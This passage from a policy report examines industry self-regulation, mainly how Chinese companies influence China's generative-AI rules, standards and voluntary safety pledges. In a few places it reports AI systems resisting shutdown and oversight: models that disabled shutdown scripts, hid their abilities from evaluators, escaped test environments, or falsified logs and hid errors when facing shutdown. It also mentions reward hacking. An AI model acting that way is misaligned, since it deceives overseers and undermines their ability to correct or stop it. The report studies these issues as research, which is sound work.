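The code continues to gain signatories. The French group QuotaClimat joined in October 2026 at the Commission's invitation, becoming the first signatory to specialize in climate information (Torrente, *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA*, 2026). New members may make the code better informed, but they also lend credibility to a code from which some of the largest platforms have removed obligations. Just before the change, EDMO warned that without stronger enforcement the code could remain "performative rather than impactful".

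### Negotiated rulemaking and the courts

Besides higher compliance, American supporters of negotiated rulemaking expected final rules to arrive sooner and fewer people to sue.

The legal scholar Cary Coglianese tested the claims about delay and lawsuits in *Assessing Consensus* (1997), using rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). He found that negotiated rules took about as long as other rules. Of the agency's 12 completed negotiated rules, six ended up in court, a higher rate than for its significant rules in general. There was also less litigation to prevent than people thought. Coglianese found that about a quarter of the agency's rules led to lawsuits, not the 80% that officials often cited. He argued that negotiation creates new disputes over who gets a seat, what the agreement means and whether the agency has kept to it.

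In *Assessing the Assessors* (2000), Philip Harter, a lawyer who had helped develop the procedure, objected to how Coglianese had measured the time each rule took. He also argued that many of the lawsuits against negotiated rules were minor and soon settled. Coglianese answered that the same allowances must be made for ordinary rules, which also sit idle for months and attract minor lawsuits.

Twelve rules were too few for either side to prove its case. But agencies were supposed to choose negotiation where agreement looked likely, which should have made its results look better, and Coglianese still found no clear advantage. Together with Freeman and Langbein's interviews, his finding suggests that taking part can leave people more satisfied with a rule without making them less willing to challenge it. The dispute was about delay and lawsuits, so it doesn't show whether firms that negotiated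 a rule later complied with it better.

### Sanctions, outside checks and shared harm

American nuclear power is a more encouraging case. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its own plants. Joseph Rees, whose research King and Lenox discuss, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. INPO twice gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown. Rees called the commission a "gorilla in the closet". The industry also had few companies, and regulation limited competition between them. The evidence for his conclusion is weaker than the evidence in the studies of Responsible Care, though, because almost every operator joined INPO at once, leaving no one to compare them with.

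King and Lenox suggested from this contrast that an industry code may need sanctions from "informed outsiders". Outsiders are needed because a trade association depends on its members and antitrust law limits how it can punish them. They must also be informed, which is harder to arrange. King and Lenox could do their study only because the chemical industry is among the most closely measured in the United States.

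Even a competent and honest outside auditor can fail to make a company comply. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes how Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its users. Its auditor rejected the company's reasons and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, but the audit did not change the site.

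The penalties in the Digital Services Act may do more. The European Commission has fined the online marketplace AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe and counterfeit goods. On 3 December 2026, it preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, which could lead to a fine of up to 6% of Meta's worldwide turnover (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission says the risk stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk assessments. Meta can still contest the finding, but if the finding is correct, the company documented the risk for years without dealing with it. Neither case concerns the disinformation code, and it is too early to know whether the threat of similar fines will make platforms keep their remaining commitments.

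The third difference between these codes is shared harm. Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* that the cost of one firm's failure often falls on the whole industry. This helps explain why such codes exist. Jennifer Nash notes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy. But when firms share a reputation, each is also tempted to let the others do the work of protecting it. The Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, an Australian study of Responsible Care, suggests that most firms may comply voluntarily only if someone forces the free-riding minority to comply too. An industry can also protect its reputation through publicity instead of cleaner factories. This is harder for nuclear operators, because one serious accident could threaten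 all their plants.

Platforms have even less reason to police each other. Twitter's withdrawal did not obviously harm Google or Meta, and it showed them that a large company could leave the code. TikTok's conditional promise suggests that platforms watch their competitors mainly to avoid doing more than their rivals.

INPO combined sanctions, expert inspection and a strong sense of shared danger, so no one can tell from its record which of them mattered most. After 2005, Responsible Care had a shared reputation and outside auditors, but no regulator enforced the code, and researchers could not detect any improvement from the audits. The lack of sanctions is the most likely reason, although comparing two such different industries can't prove it.

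## How Chinese firms take part in writing generative AI rules and standards

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, can keep a chatbot off the market, a stronger sanction than any behind Responsible Care. But its main job since its founding in 2014 has been to control online content, and it has limited technical expertise in AI. When its officials met ByteDance, the creator of TikTok, to discuss the company's algorithms, they understood so little of the detail that ByteDance's staff resorted to metaphors. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cites this story from the Wall Street Journal. The paper describes in detail how the CAC writes its rules and is based partly on conversations with advisers who helped draft them.

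### From idea to published draft

Senior Party leaders set broad priorities, and one of the CAC's bureaus then takes charge of a regulation. The bureau consults lawyers and engineers from universities, think tanks and companies, sometimes more than a hundred for a single regulation. Most only give opinions, but officials ask some to write parts of the text. There may be a formal drafting group, but the CAC does not always announce its members. The bureau sends its text to the rest of the CAC and to other ministries before the CAC publishes a draft for public comment. Officials then revise the draft, consult the ministries again and issue the final version, often co-signed by several ministries.

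Sheehan's earlier *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) calls the policymaking process a "policy funnel". Party ideology limits what anyone may propose, but within those limits scholars, journalists and companies argue quite openly about AI, and officials choose among their ideas. President Xi Jinping does not appear to have dictated the details of any AI regulation.

Public comment comes late in this process, after officials have chosen what a regulation covers and how it defines its terms. A company can influence those choices if its engineers advise the bureau at the start. This early advice is the hardest part for outsiders to see, so public comment, the best-documented stage of Chinese consultation, may matter least.

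Companies give some early advice through industry bodies that the government created. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance was founded in 2017 at the request of several ministries, and its members include private companies, state-owned companies and universities. A think tank under the industry ministry, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), leads it in practice. In 2019 the CAC asked the alliance to set up a committee on AI and online content. The committee held workshops with leading platform companies and drafted a pledge for them on recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what each user sees. It also wrote technical requirements, which by 2020 had become a certificate available to companies. In addition, it asked companies to submit examples of software for making or detecting deepfakes.

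The CAC issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms at the end of 2021. Sheehan describes the committee as a place where officials learned about the technology and tried out ideas, but this does not show that a company wrote a particular clause.

The influence of Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, is easier to trace. By early 2020 the authorities were planning to regulate deepfakes, and Tencent had large commercial plans for AI-generated media. In May 2020 its research institute published a report that called the word "deepfake" "amateur and unscientific" and proposed "deep synthesis" instead, a term Chinese state media had never used. In January 2022 the CAC published draft rules on "deep synthesis" that did not use the word "deepfake".

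The term's origin at Tencent is well documented, but how it reached the drafters is not. Tencent's lobbyists may have pressed for it, or officials may have picked it up from policy debates. It is also unclear whether Tencent gained. Officials had mostly worried about face-swapping, but the report, written to show how useful the technology was, described many other kinds of AI-generated content. The final rules covered those too, so Tencent may have helped bring about a regulation that was milder but applied to more of its products.

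Influence from outside industry is better documented. In 2020 a magazine exposé described how the algorithms of two food delivery companies, Meituan and Ele.me, pushed riders to run red lights. Advisers who worked on the recommendation rules told Sheehan that the article and the public anger it caused were the reason the rules protect workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm. Nobody involved has given a comparable account of Tencent's role.

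### The 2023 measures on generative AI

The CAC published draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023, about four months after the release of ChatGPT, and accepted comments until 10 May. The final version followed in July and took effect on 15 August. The table compares an English translation of the draft, Huang, Toner and colleagues' *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), with one of the final text, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), from AGORA, an archive of AI laws.

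| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Take effective measures to make it more so |
| What the system generates | Must be true and accurate | Take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Prohibited content | Filter it and, within three months, retrain the model so that it does not recur | Stop and remove it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities |
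| Security assessment before launch | All services offered to the public | Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | No specific ban |
| Over-reliance and addiction | Protect all users | Protect minors |
| Fines under the measures themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

The final text also exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Lawyers had disagreed about whether the draft covered them.

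Several of the draft's demands were impossible to meet. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet and cannot guarantee that all of it is true, or that a model will never invent a fact. Industry representatives and lawyers in China said this publicly during the consultation, according to *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* (Sun and Zeng, 2023). Small firms had a further problem if they built on free models, because they could not describe training data that the models' makers had not disclosed.

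In a later comparison, Sun and Zeng's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* describes the main change as a move from duties about results to duties about conduct. If a chatbot invented a court case, its provider would have broken the April rule on accuracy. Under the July rule, the provider can argue that it took effective measures that failed in this case. The July rule is more realistic, but a regulator will find it harder to prove a violation, and a firm can more easily satisfy the rule with documents.

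Removing the fine probably mattered less than it seems, because the maximum was about US$13,920 (Zhang 2023, *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized*, US Law Library of Congress), which a company the size of Tencent would hardly notice. Officials can still order a service to suspend operations, and they can punish violations under China's cybersecurity, data and privacy laws.

Officials relaxed requirements that firms could not meet or would find expensive, but they did not give way on political content. Both the draft and the final text require services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion or separatism. The final text also prohibits content that harms the nation's image and extends these duties to users. It requires providers to give inspectors technical and data support, whereas the draft mainly required descriptions of data and algorithms.

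Companies may well have won some of these concessions. Sun and Zeng write that several changes "appear attributable" to feedback from industry and legal experts, and name Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime, YITU, Megvii and CloudWalk, along with research institutes linked to government. But this is an inference from the match between the complaints and the changes, and at least two other groups wanted some of the same things.

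Academics and other government agencies may also have influenced the final measures. Seven Chinese scholars had proposed limiting the security assessment to services that really could influence public opinion, as the final text does. Six more agencies joined the CAC in issuing the measures, including the ministries responsible for science and industry, whose work includes promoting AI. New co-signatories can change a regulation considerably. When China's competition authority co-signed the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, the final version gained a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic practices. Sheehan thinks the authority was most likely responsible for that ban. The science and industry ministries could likewise have softened the 2023 measures, with or without encouragement from companies.

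The timing also raises doubts about how much the public comments mattered. The CAC approved the final text internally on 23 May, only 13 days after the comment period closed. Officials could have read the main submissions in that time, but companies that got the text changed may well have done so through private contacts.

### The rules on AI companions

The CAC's next major consultation on chatbots led to final rules that contained both concessions to industry and stricter duties. On 27 December 2025 the CAC published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally, such as virtual friends and romantic partners. The CAC and four other agencies issued the final version on 10 April 2026, and Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* reports that it came into force on 15 July.

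Narrowing the scope of the rules was probably the change that helped industry most. Singer and Sheehan (2026) pointed out in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* that the draft's definition could have covered nearly every public chatbot, since most of them sound human and will discuss feelings if a user wants to. The final rules apply only to services that provide sustained emotional interaction. They explicitly exclude customer service, question-answering tools and productivity assistants, according to Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*. A company with a general chatbot and a separate companion app can now expect the strictest duties to fall mainly on the app.

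Officials also softened a duty about suicide. The draft required a human employee to take over the conversation when a user clearly stated an intention to commit suicide or self-harm. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue of the AI Safety in China newsletter from the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reports that providers must now take "necessary intervention measures" and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Large services therefore don't have to keep trained staff ready at all hours. The change may also be better for users. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum had warned that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make the crisis worse.

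The final rules are stricter than the draft in most respects on protecting children. They ban virtual partners, virtual relatives and other simulated intimate relationships for minors, whereas the draft would have allowed emotional companionship with a guardian's consent. Providers must offer several modes for different age groups instead of a single "minor mode". They may not generate content that could lead minors to copy dangerous behaviour, feel extreme emotions or develop bad habits.

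The change to parental consent is harder to classify. Concordia AI counts it as a tightening because the final rules specifically require consent for users under 14. But the draft required a guardian's explicit consent before any minor could use an emotional companionship service, so the final consent requirement looks narrower, even though the final rules ban the most intimate services for all minors.

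Concordia AI had expected the CAC to drop duties that companies would struggle to carry out at scale, and the final text matched that expectation. But its newsletter does not trace any of the changes to a particular company's comments. Officials also had their own reasons to ease the rules. Singer and Sheehan had predicted a narrower scope because the CAC would not want to damage China's competitiveness in AI, a concern that could apply even if no company lobbied.

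The ban on virtual partners for minors closes part of the market, and companies probably did not ask for it. Final texts elsewhere in the Chinese system do not always favour industry either. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued rules on ethics reviews of AI projects. The draft had told companies, universities and research institutes to set up ethics committees "where conditions permit". The final version removed that phrase, so the committees are no longer optional. It is unclear whether they will ever stop a project.

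### How standards turn a rule into a test

The 2023 measures required companies to uphold core socialist values but did not specify how to show that a model did so. The standards committee TC260, which works under the CAC's guidance, supplied the tests. The CAC more closely coordinated its rules on labelling AI-generated content with the accompanying standard, and both took effect on the same day.

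TC260 published a draft standard for generative AI in October 2023. According to Sheehan, it would have required each training dataset to contain less than 4% objectionable material and more than 90% of a model's answers to sensitive prompts to be acceptable. Sensitive subjects included ideology, politics, race and gender. The draft would also have limited how many sensitive questions a model could refuse to answer. Without that limit, a company could have passed by making its chatbot refuse every question about politics.

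Suppose an evaluator asks a model 1,000 sensitive questions. Under the draft, the model could give up to 99 unacceptable answers and still pass. If the committee had set the threshold at 95%, the limit would have been 49. Raising the threshold by five percentage points in a technical document could thus roughly halve the number of failures allowed, without any change to the regulation. The definition of "acceptable" matters just as much, because a lenient evaluator can pass a model that a strict one would fail.

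In April 2025, China adopted a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. It sets specific criteria for evaluating a service before release and requires providers to be able to respond quickly to emergencies, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The "T" marks the standard as recommended, so companies may choose another method, but doing so would be risky because the standard describes how to meet the safety goals of measures that officials enforce before launch.

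The best-documented case of companies drafting AI standards involves a different organisation, CAICT, which introduced China's first industry standards for assessing generative AI products in 2023. Sun and Zeng report that more than 40 organisations drafted them, including Baidu, SenseTime, Xiaomi and NetEase, and see this as part of an effort by large AI companies to form interest groups and influence policymakers. This evidence establishes that the companies took part, but not who proposed a test, who opposed it or whether the final version was weaker than the first. Finding that out would require the successive drafts and each company's comments on them.

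People and organisations other than companies also take part in TC260. The legal scholar Hong Yanqing is a member and often helps draft standards, and Concordia AI joined the committee's new working group on AI safety in 2026. This gives Concordia AI inside knowledge of the process, but also some interest in presenting it favourably.

While the companion rules were still in draft, TC260 asked for submissions on an accompanying standard. Hong proposed a definition of "emotional interaction" that would determine which conversations fell under the regulation. A conversation would qualify if it met any two of three criteria: the system actively recognises the user's emotions, the results affect its replies, and it answers in a structured, empathetic style.

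Under this proposal, a company could avoid the rules by switching off emotion recognition. The system would then fail the first criterion, and also the second, because it would have no results to act on. It could remain as warm and sympathetic as before and still meet only one of the three criteria. Companies might also dispute whether a language model that picks up on sadness in a message is "recognising" emotion. The proposal was only one contribution to the debate, and Hong discussed its possible pitfalls.

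### The three safety governance frameworks

TC260 also publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, which surveys the risks of AI and recommends ways to deal with them. It released version 1.0 in September 2024, version 2.0 in September 2025, and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. The framework is guidance and carries no penalties of its own, but it influences later rules. TC260 based its plan for a system of AI safety standards partly on the first version. Version 2.0 listed addiction to humanlike AI products as a risk, and the CAC published its draft rules on AI companions about three months later.

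Companies that help with the framework have a chance to influence which risks officials take up next. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that the committee organised specialist bodies, research institutes and companies to research and write it under the CAC's guidance. The official announcement in Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two of the specialist bodies, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology support centre, but mentions companies only as a group. These sources show that companies took part, but not how much of the text came from them or whether they had any risks removed.

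Industry does not appear to have removed everything embarrassing from Version 3.0. The document describes reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of a test environment and into real computer systems. It warns that AI may be starting to improve itself at a pace people cannot foresee or control, and calls for research into shared rules on catastrophic risks. It also criticises the makers of closed models, whose inner workings only the company can see, because outsiders can hardly check their safety mechanisms.

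Companies may have accepted this language because they agree with it, or because a warning requires little of them until it becomes a test. Standards for AI agents, which carry out tasks and use other software on a person's behalf, should provide some evidence of which explanation is right. In 2026 TC260 published a 90-page report that identified 11 security threats from agents and proposed eight new standards, six of them as priorities for the next year or two. If those standards set demanding tests for the behaviour that version 3.0 describes, and companies on the committee support them, it will seem more likely that the companies agree with the warnings.

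### Filing before launch, and what companies did afterwards

The main compliance outcome in China is filing, which began as simple registration. Under the 2021 rules, companies that deployed a recommendation algorithm that could influence public opinion had to register it within ten working days. They had to describe the algorithm, list its training datasets and submit their own security assessment. The CAC published only a limited version of each filing, because much of the rest was commercially sensitive. Some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app.

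When generative AI arrived in 2023, officials began to use the register more like a licensing system. They accepted a filing only once they were satisfied that the model was safe enough, which they at first judged through informal exchanges with the company. Sun and Zeng cite a report that 11 companies had completed their filings and received approval by 4 September 2023, less than three weeks after the measures took effect. Some may have filed voluntarily to reduce later legal risk.

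An accepted filing is evidence that a company gave officials the information they wanted and that its model's political and social content satisfied them at the time. It is stronger evidence than a signed pledge, because the company had to do the work before it could launch. But much of the evidence comes from the company's own assessment, and a model can behave differently after an update or when users ask questions the testers did not think of.

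Filing is also little help in judging whether taking part in drafting made any difference. Every company with a service that could influence public opinion must file, whether or not it advised the CAC or sat on a standards committee. If Baidu and a start-up that took no part in drafting both pass, it may be only because they had to pass before launch. A list of approved services leaves out companies that failed, gave up or decided not to apply, so it cannot be used to calculate a compliance rate.

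The food delivery companies offer rare evidence of how Chinese firms responded internally to a rule. In July 2022 an engineering manager at one of the two platforms told Sheehan that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top engineering priority. Meituan stated in its public filing that it calculated four possible delivery times and gave riders the longest. These accounts suggest that the companies committed significant staff to the work, though anecdotal evidence indicates that riders' work remained gruelling. The companies had not asked for the clause that protects riders. They appear to have responded to public anger and government pressure, so their case shows that a Chinese rule can change a product without industry participation.

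The penalties written into the rules understate that pressure. The 2023 measures provide for warnings, public criticism, orders to correct a problem and suspension of the service. The draft companion rules, in the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), listed much the same penalties. Neither set a fine of its own. But the authorities have imposed harsher penalties, even without a dedicated regulation on algorithms. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, said in 2016 that the company's news app, Toutiao, should not try to teach its users values. State media attacked the app for months. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned another ByteDance product, a joke-sharing app. Zhang publicly apologised and promised that the company's algorithms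 would better reflect national values.

Companies that remember 2018 have a strong reason to obey the rules on political content whether or not they accept the norm behind them, so their compliance is not evidence that they have internalised it. The same history may affect consultation, since a company is likely to present its objections as advice on how the state can achieve its goals. Tencent did this in its report on deep synthesis, where it emphasised innovation and accepted that some regulation might be necessary.

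Filing reveals much less about severe risks. A test that passes a model when 90% of its answers are acceptable suits content that does limited harm each time, such as an offensive remark. It would be far too lenient for instructions on making a biological weapon, where one correct answer could be enough. A test of answers to sensitive questions also does not measure what an agent will do when it can access a company's files and run its own code.

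Independent research suggests that a model could answer every political question to the CAC's satisfaction and still behave harmfully as an agent. Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile gave ten leading models tasks that they could complete only by doing something harmful. Eight of the models misbehaved more than 65% of the time, according to Concordia AI's summary. Some falsified logs or hid errors when they appeared to face shutdown. The researchers designed the situations to provoke this behaviour, so the figure does not describe everyday use. They also did not test whether approved services still met the filing standard.

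Officials may know more than the public, because companies give them information that the CAC does not publish, and inspectors can demand technical help and data. Outsiders have fewer ways to find out. The CAC will be the main enforcer of China's companion rules, whereas California's law on companion chatbots lets users sue, and lawsuits can make a company's internal documents public. Evidence about how Chinese developers handle severe risks therefore comes largely from outside researchers and from what the companies choose to disclose, including under their voluntary safety pledges.

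## China's AI Safety Commitments and what the signatories disclosed

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. They included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, and the start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) called it the strongest collective position that Chinese industry had taken on AI safety. The pledge carries no penalties and covers things that a company could probably neglect and still get a model approved by the CAC, such as a dedicated safety team and research into new kinds of risk. How the signatories acted on it is therefore better evidence of internalisation than whether they filed their models.

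### Who wrote the pledge and what it asks

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, drafted the pledge that the companies signed, and released it through the AI Industry Alliance, according to CAICT's report on AI safety governance (2026). CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general. It is unclear whether any company changed the wording.

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, points out that the promises carry particular weight because the ministry backs them. The alliance's earlier pledge on recommendation algorithms came before binding rules on the same subject. A company might sign because it expects the promises to become law, or because it does not want to refuse a ministry.

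The English text, China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), has six parts.

| Subject | What each company promises |
|---|---|
| Organisation | Name a leader responsible for AI safety, set up a team to assess risks, define "realistic" risk baselines, and take appropriate precautions with open-source models |
| Testing | Have specialists try to make a model misbehave (red-teaming) before releasing or updating it |
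| Data | Detect poisoned training data, encrypt operational data and restrict access to it |
| Infrastructure | Monitor hardware and software, test them for security holes and prepare for emergencies |
| Transparency | Disclose safety measures and each model's abilities, limits and risks |
| Research | Study the risks of new applications, such as AI agents and robots, and share the findings |

Some of these promises, such as having a head of AI safety, are easy to check, at least from inside the company. Others depend on the company's judgement, since it sets its own risk baseline and decides which precautions an open-source model needs. The testing clause stresses how models perform in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law, and does not mention weapons or cyberattacks. No clause commits a company to hold back a model that fails its tests.

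The Chinese pledge differs most on that last point from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which developers from several countries made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Singer found similar and sometimes identical language in the two documents and thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese pledge. But the Seoul signatories promised to define thresholds for severe risks and decide what to do if a model crossed them. Singer suggests that such thresholds may have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show support for AI. The Chinese pledge has fuller requirements on data and infrastructure security, as well as the clause on open-source models, which Chinese companies release more than most.

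Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the Seoul summit, although the organisers had approached others. MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported. All three also signed the Chinese pledge, so 14 of its original 17 signatories made only the domestic promises. It will be hard to tell whether those 14 keep their word when doing so becomes expensive, because a company that has never said which test results would delay a launch can launch after any result without breaking a promise.

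### The July 2025 disclosures

CAICT followed up by asking the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used to evaluate models. It also encouraged them to share their methods for assessing risk, and referred them to the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic.

According to CAICT, 18 companies disclosed their practices in July 2025, and there were 22 signatories by January 2026. Five of the 22 had joined only around the time of the disclosures: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the cybersecurity firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms manufacturer ZTE. So most of the original signatories must have disclosed something.

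The public got little detail about what the signatories did. CAICT and the alliance launched a website with brief summaries of 43 common practices, which Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) described as "relatively generic" and uninformative about individual companies. If each of the 18 companies had described what it did under each of the six commitments, there would have been 108 entries. Companies may have told CAICT much more in private, but outsiders can't use that information to check their compliance.

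The pledge describes signatories as "subject to the oversight of all stakeholders" but does not provide for an independent audit. CAICT's own tests do not make up for this, because it has usually published the results without naming the companies. For example, it reports that language models hallucinate in more than 10% of their outputs, and models that also handle images or sound in more than 30%, but these figures do not show customers which company has the worst model.

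The published tests also covered few of the risks that worry safety researchers. In 2025 they dealt only with hallucinations and the security of coding models, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. CAICT released a broader benchmark in February 2026 that includes deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new subjects. In the benchmark's first results, which covered agents that run on phones and other devices, many agents could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

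European reviewers of the disinformation code could grade what each platform reported, but the Chinese summaries contain too little for a similar review. Although they show that most signatories answered a request from a ministry's think tank, they are weak evidence of how any company tests its models.

In its 2026 report, CAICT explains that large firms usually assign AI safety to one business department, although managing an AI system also involves IT, research and legal staff. That department then struggles to coordinate the others, a problem CAICT describes as a small department trying to move a large group. CAICT had little reason to exaggerate this weakness, since it promotes the pledge and thanks Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu for their help with the report. A company can therefore keep its promise to set up a safety team without giving the team enough authority to delay a product.

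### The dispute over DeepSeek and the Seoul pledge

On 26 July 2025, CAICT and several other institutions released a revised set of commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) described DeepSeek as "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments" and said that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul pledge had fulfilled it. A reply called the article highly misleading. According to the reply, the supposed second round was only the alliance's plan for future work, which companies had not yet signed, and DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they were carrying out the original pledge.

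The original documents mostly support the reply about DeepSeek. CAICT's announcement includes the full revised text and names no company as a signatory. The text was launched by the members of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which was founded by universities, state-backed laboratories and government think tanks. Alibaba and Tencent are also missing from the document, so DeepSeek's absence is not evidence of its attitude. Concordia AI also described the five new companies as joining the original 17, which suggests that DeepSeek had not withdrawn.

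DeepSeek was one of the 17 original signatories, but it is easy to miss in the English list because the translator rendered its Chinese name literally as "DeepQuest". More significantly, Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, was not among the original signatories or the five that joined later.

The reply was less accurate in calling the revised text a work plan. The document consists of seven commitments, though CAICT did name disclosure and testing with the signatories as its next steps. The first five commitments are almost unchanged. The sixth now covers the misuse of AI in high-risk situations, but it no longer includes a promise to assess "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots. The seventh promises international cooperation and public education. The new version is therefore a little stronger on misuse but weaker on loss of control.

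CAICT counted 18 reporting companies, which is consistent with the reply's claim that DeepSeek had disclosed its practices. But the published summaries were so general that a disclosure by DeepSeek would not show whether it had kept its promises.

AI Frontiers' claim about the Seoul pledge was better supported, but too broad. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), a comparison of eight developers, reported in November 2025 that Zhipu, now also called Z.ai, had published a safety framework and was still putting it into practice. It described OpenAI the same way. Zhipu had therefore fulfilled part of the pledge, the part outsiders can most easily see. The institute, an American nonprofit, relied partly on companies' own survey answers and did not assess MiniMax or 01.AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba could not have broken the pledge because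 they never signed it.

### What companies have done since

The alliance led a separate pledge on the safety of AI agents, which 13 Chinese companies signed in early February 2026. The pledge was timely, because within weeks an agent called OpenClaw had spread so quickly in China that several government agencies issued security warnings about it. The alliance then began collecting good practices from cloud providers and testing their security. Concordia AI does not report any changes that signatories made because of the agent pledge.

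Binding rules had a more visible effect. Around the beginning of July 2026, Alibaba and ByteDance announced that they were taking agent features of their Qwen and Doubao chatbots offline because of new rules on humanlike AI, according to Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026). Alibaba said its features would stay offline until it had worked out how to comply. The comparison with the two pledges is indirect, because the rules deal with emotional companionship, which neither pledge covers. But both companies withdrew popular kinds of features before the rules took effect, and there is no record of either pledge leading to a similar sacrifice.

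Part of the first commitment is now also a legal requirement, because companies have to set up ethics committees for their AI work. A safety committee founded after April 2026 is therefore poor evidence that a company is keeping a voluntary promise. AI Safety in China reports that CAICT may open a centre to provide ethics reviews.

The most detailed Chinese framework for severe risks came from a state-backed laboratory that had not signed the company pledge. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published red lines and earlier warning signs for dangers including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. They also tested 18 leading models against them. This brought Chinese risk testing closer to British and American practice, and the laboratory used the British government's evaluation software.

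But Shanghai AI Lab can't make companies submit their models. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo found little public evidence that the lab has legal authority to demand access before a release, or that its findings automatically affect regulators' decisions. The lab also develops models, so companies may be reluctant to show unreleased work to a competitor.

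By late 2026 several developers had taken steps that go beyond content control. Concordia AI reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in September, which can give a developer time to find problems before everyone has the model. In October it reported curbs on cyber offence in Moonshot's Kimi and efforts by DeepSeek to reduce reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* noted in 2025 that Alibaba had published a report on its alignment measures, red-teaming and content screening.

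It is hard to credit the pledge with much of this. Moonshot had not signed it, and DeepSeek also had a commercial reason to act, because customers do not want an agent that fakes its work. The measures also have to be weighed against the models' growing abilities. In May 2026, Concordia AI's own monitoring found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, Concordia reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

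ByteDance's new AI data and safety department is another ambiguous case. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) places it at the same level of the company as Seed, which develops ByteDance's models, and Douyin, its Chinese video app. That seems to address CAICT's complaint about safety teams confined to a business department. However, the new unit grew out of a data team formed in 2023, and most of its reported work is finding, generating, cleaning and checking training data. Its head, Wang Yinglei, previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. The report gives no indication that the department can stop a release, so its rank does not yet show that ByteDance has given safety staff real authority.

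### Safety as a compliance obligation

Alvin Wang Graylin, who also contributed to the report from the 2026 World AI Conference, concluded that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. According to Graylin, developers follow government rules and already find them burdensome. They pay comparatively little attention to the misuse of AI for weapons, and loss of control is largely absent from their priorities.

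Graylin based this on conversations in Shanghai with unnamed people, including practitioners and contacts close to the regulators. Graylin and colleagues do not say how many lab employees Graylin spoke to, which companies they worked for or what questions they answered. It is also unclear how far the employees themselves described their attitude as compliance and how far that was Graylin's interpretation.

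Several of them also argued that American chip restrictions make labs more likely to cut corners on safety, because they have less computing power for testing. Chinese labs want those restrictions lifted, so they had a reason to say they lacked the computing power for safety work. The complaint may still be true, but red-teaming a model takes far less computing power than training it, and appointing a head of safety doesn't require any.

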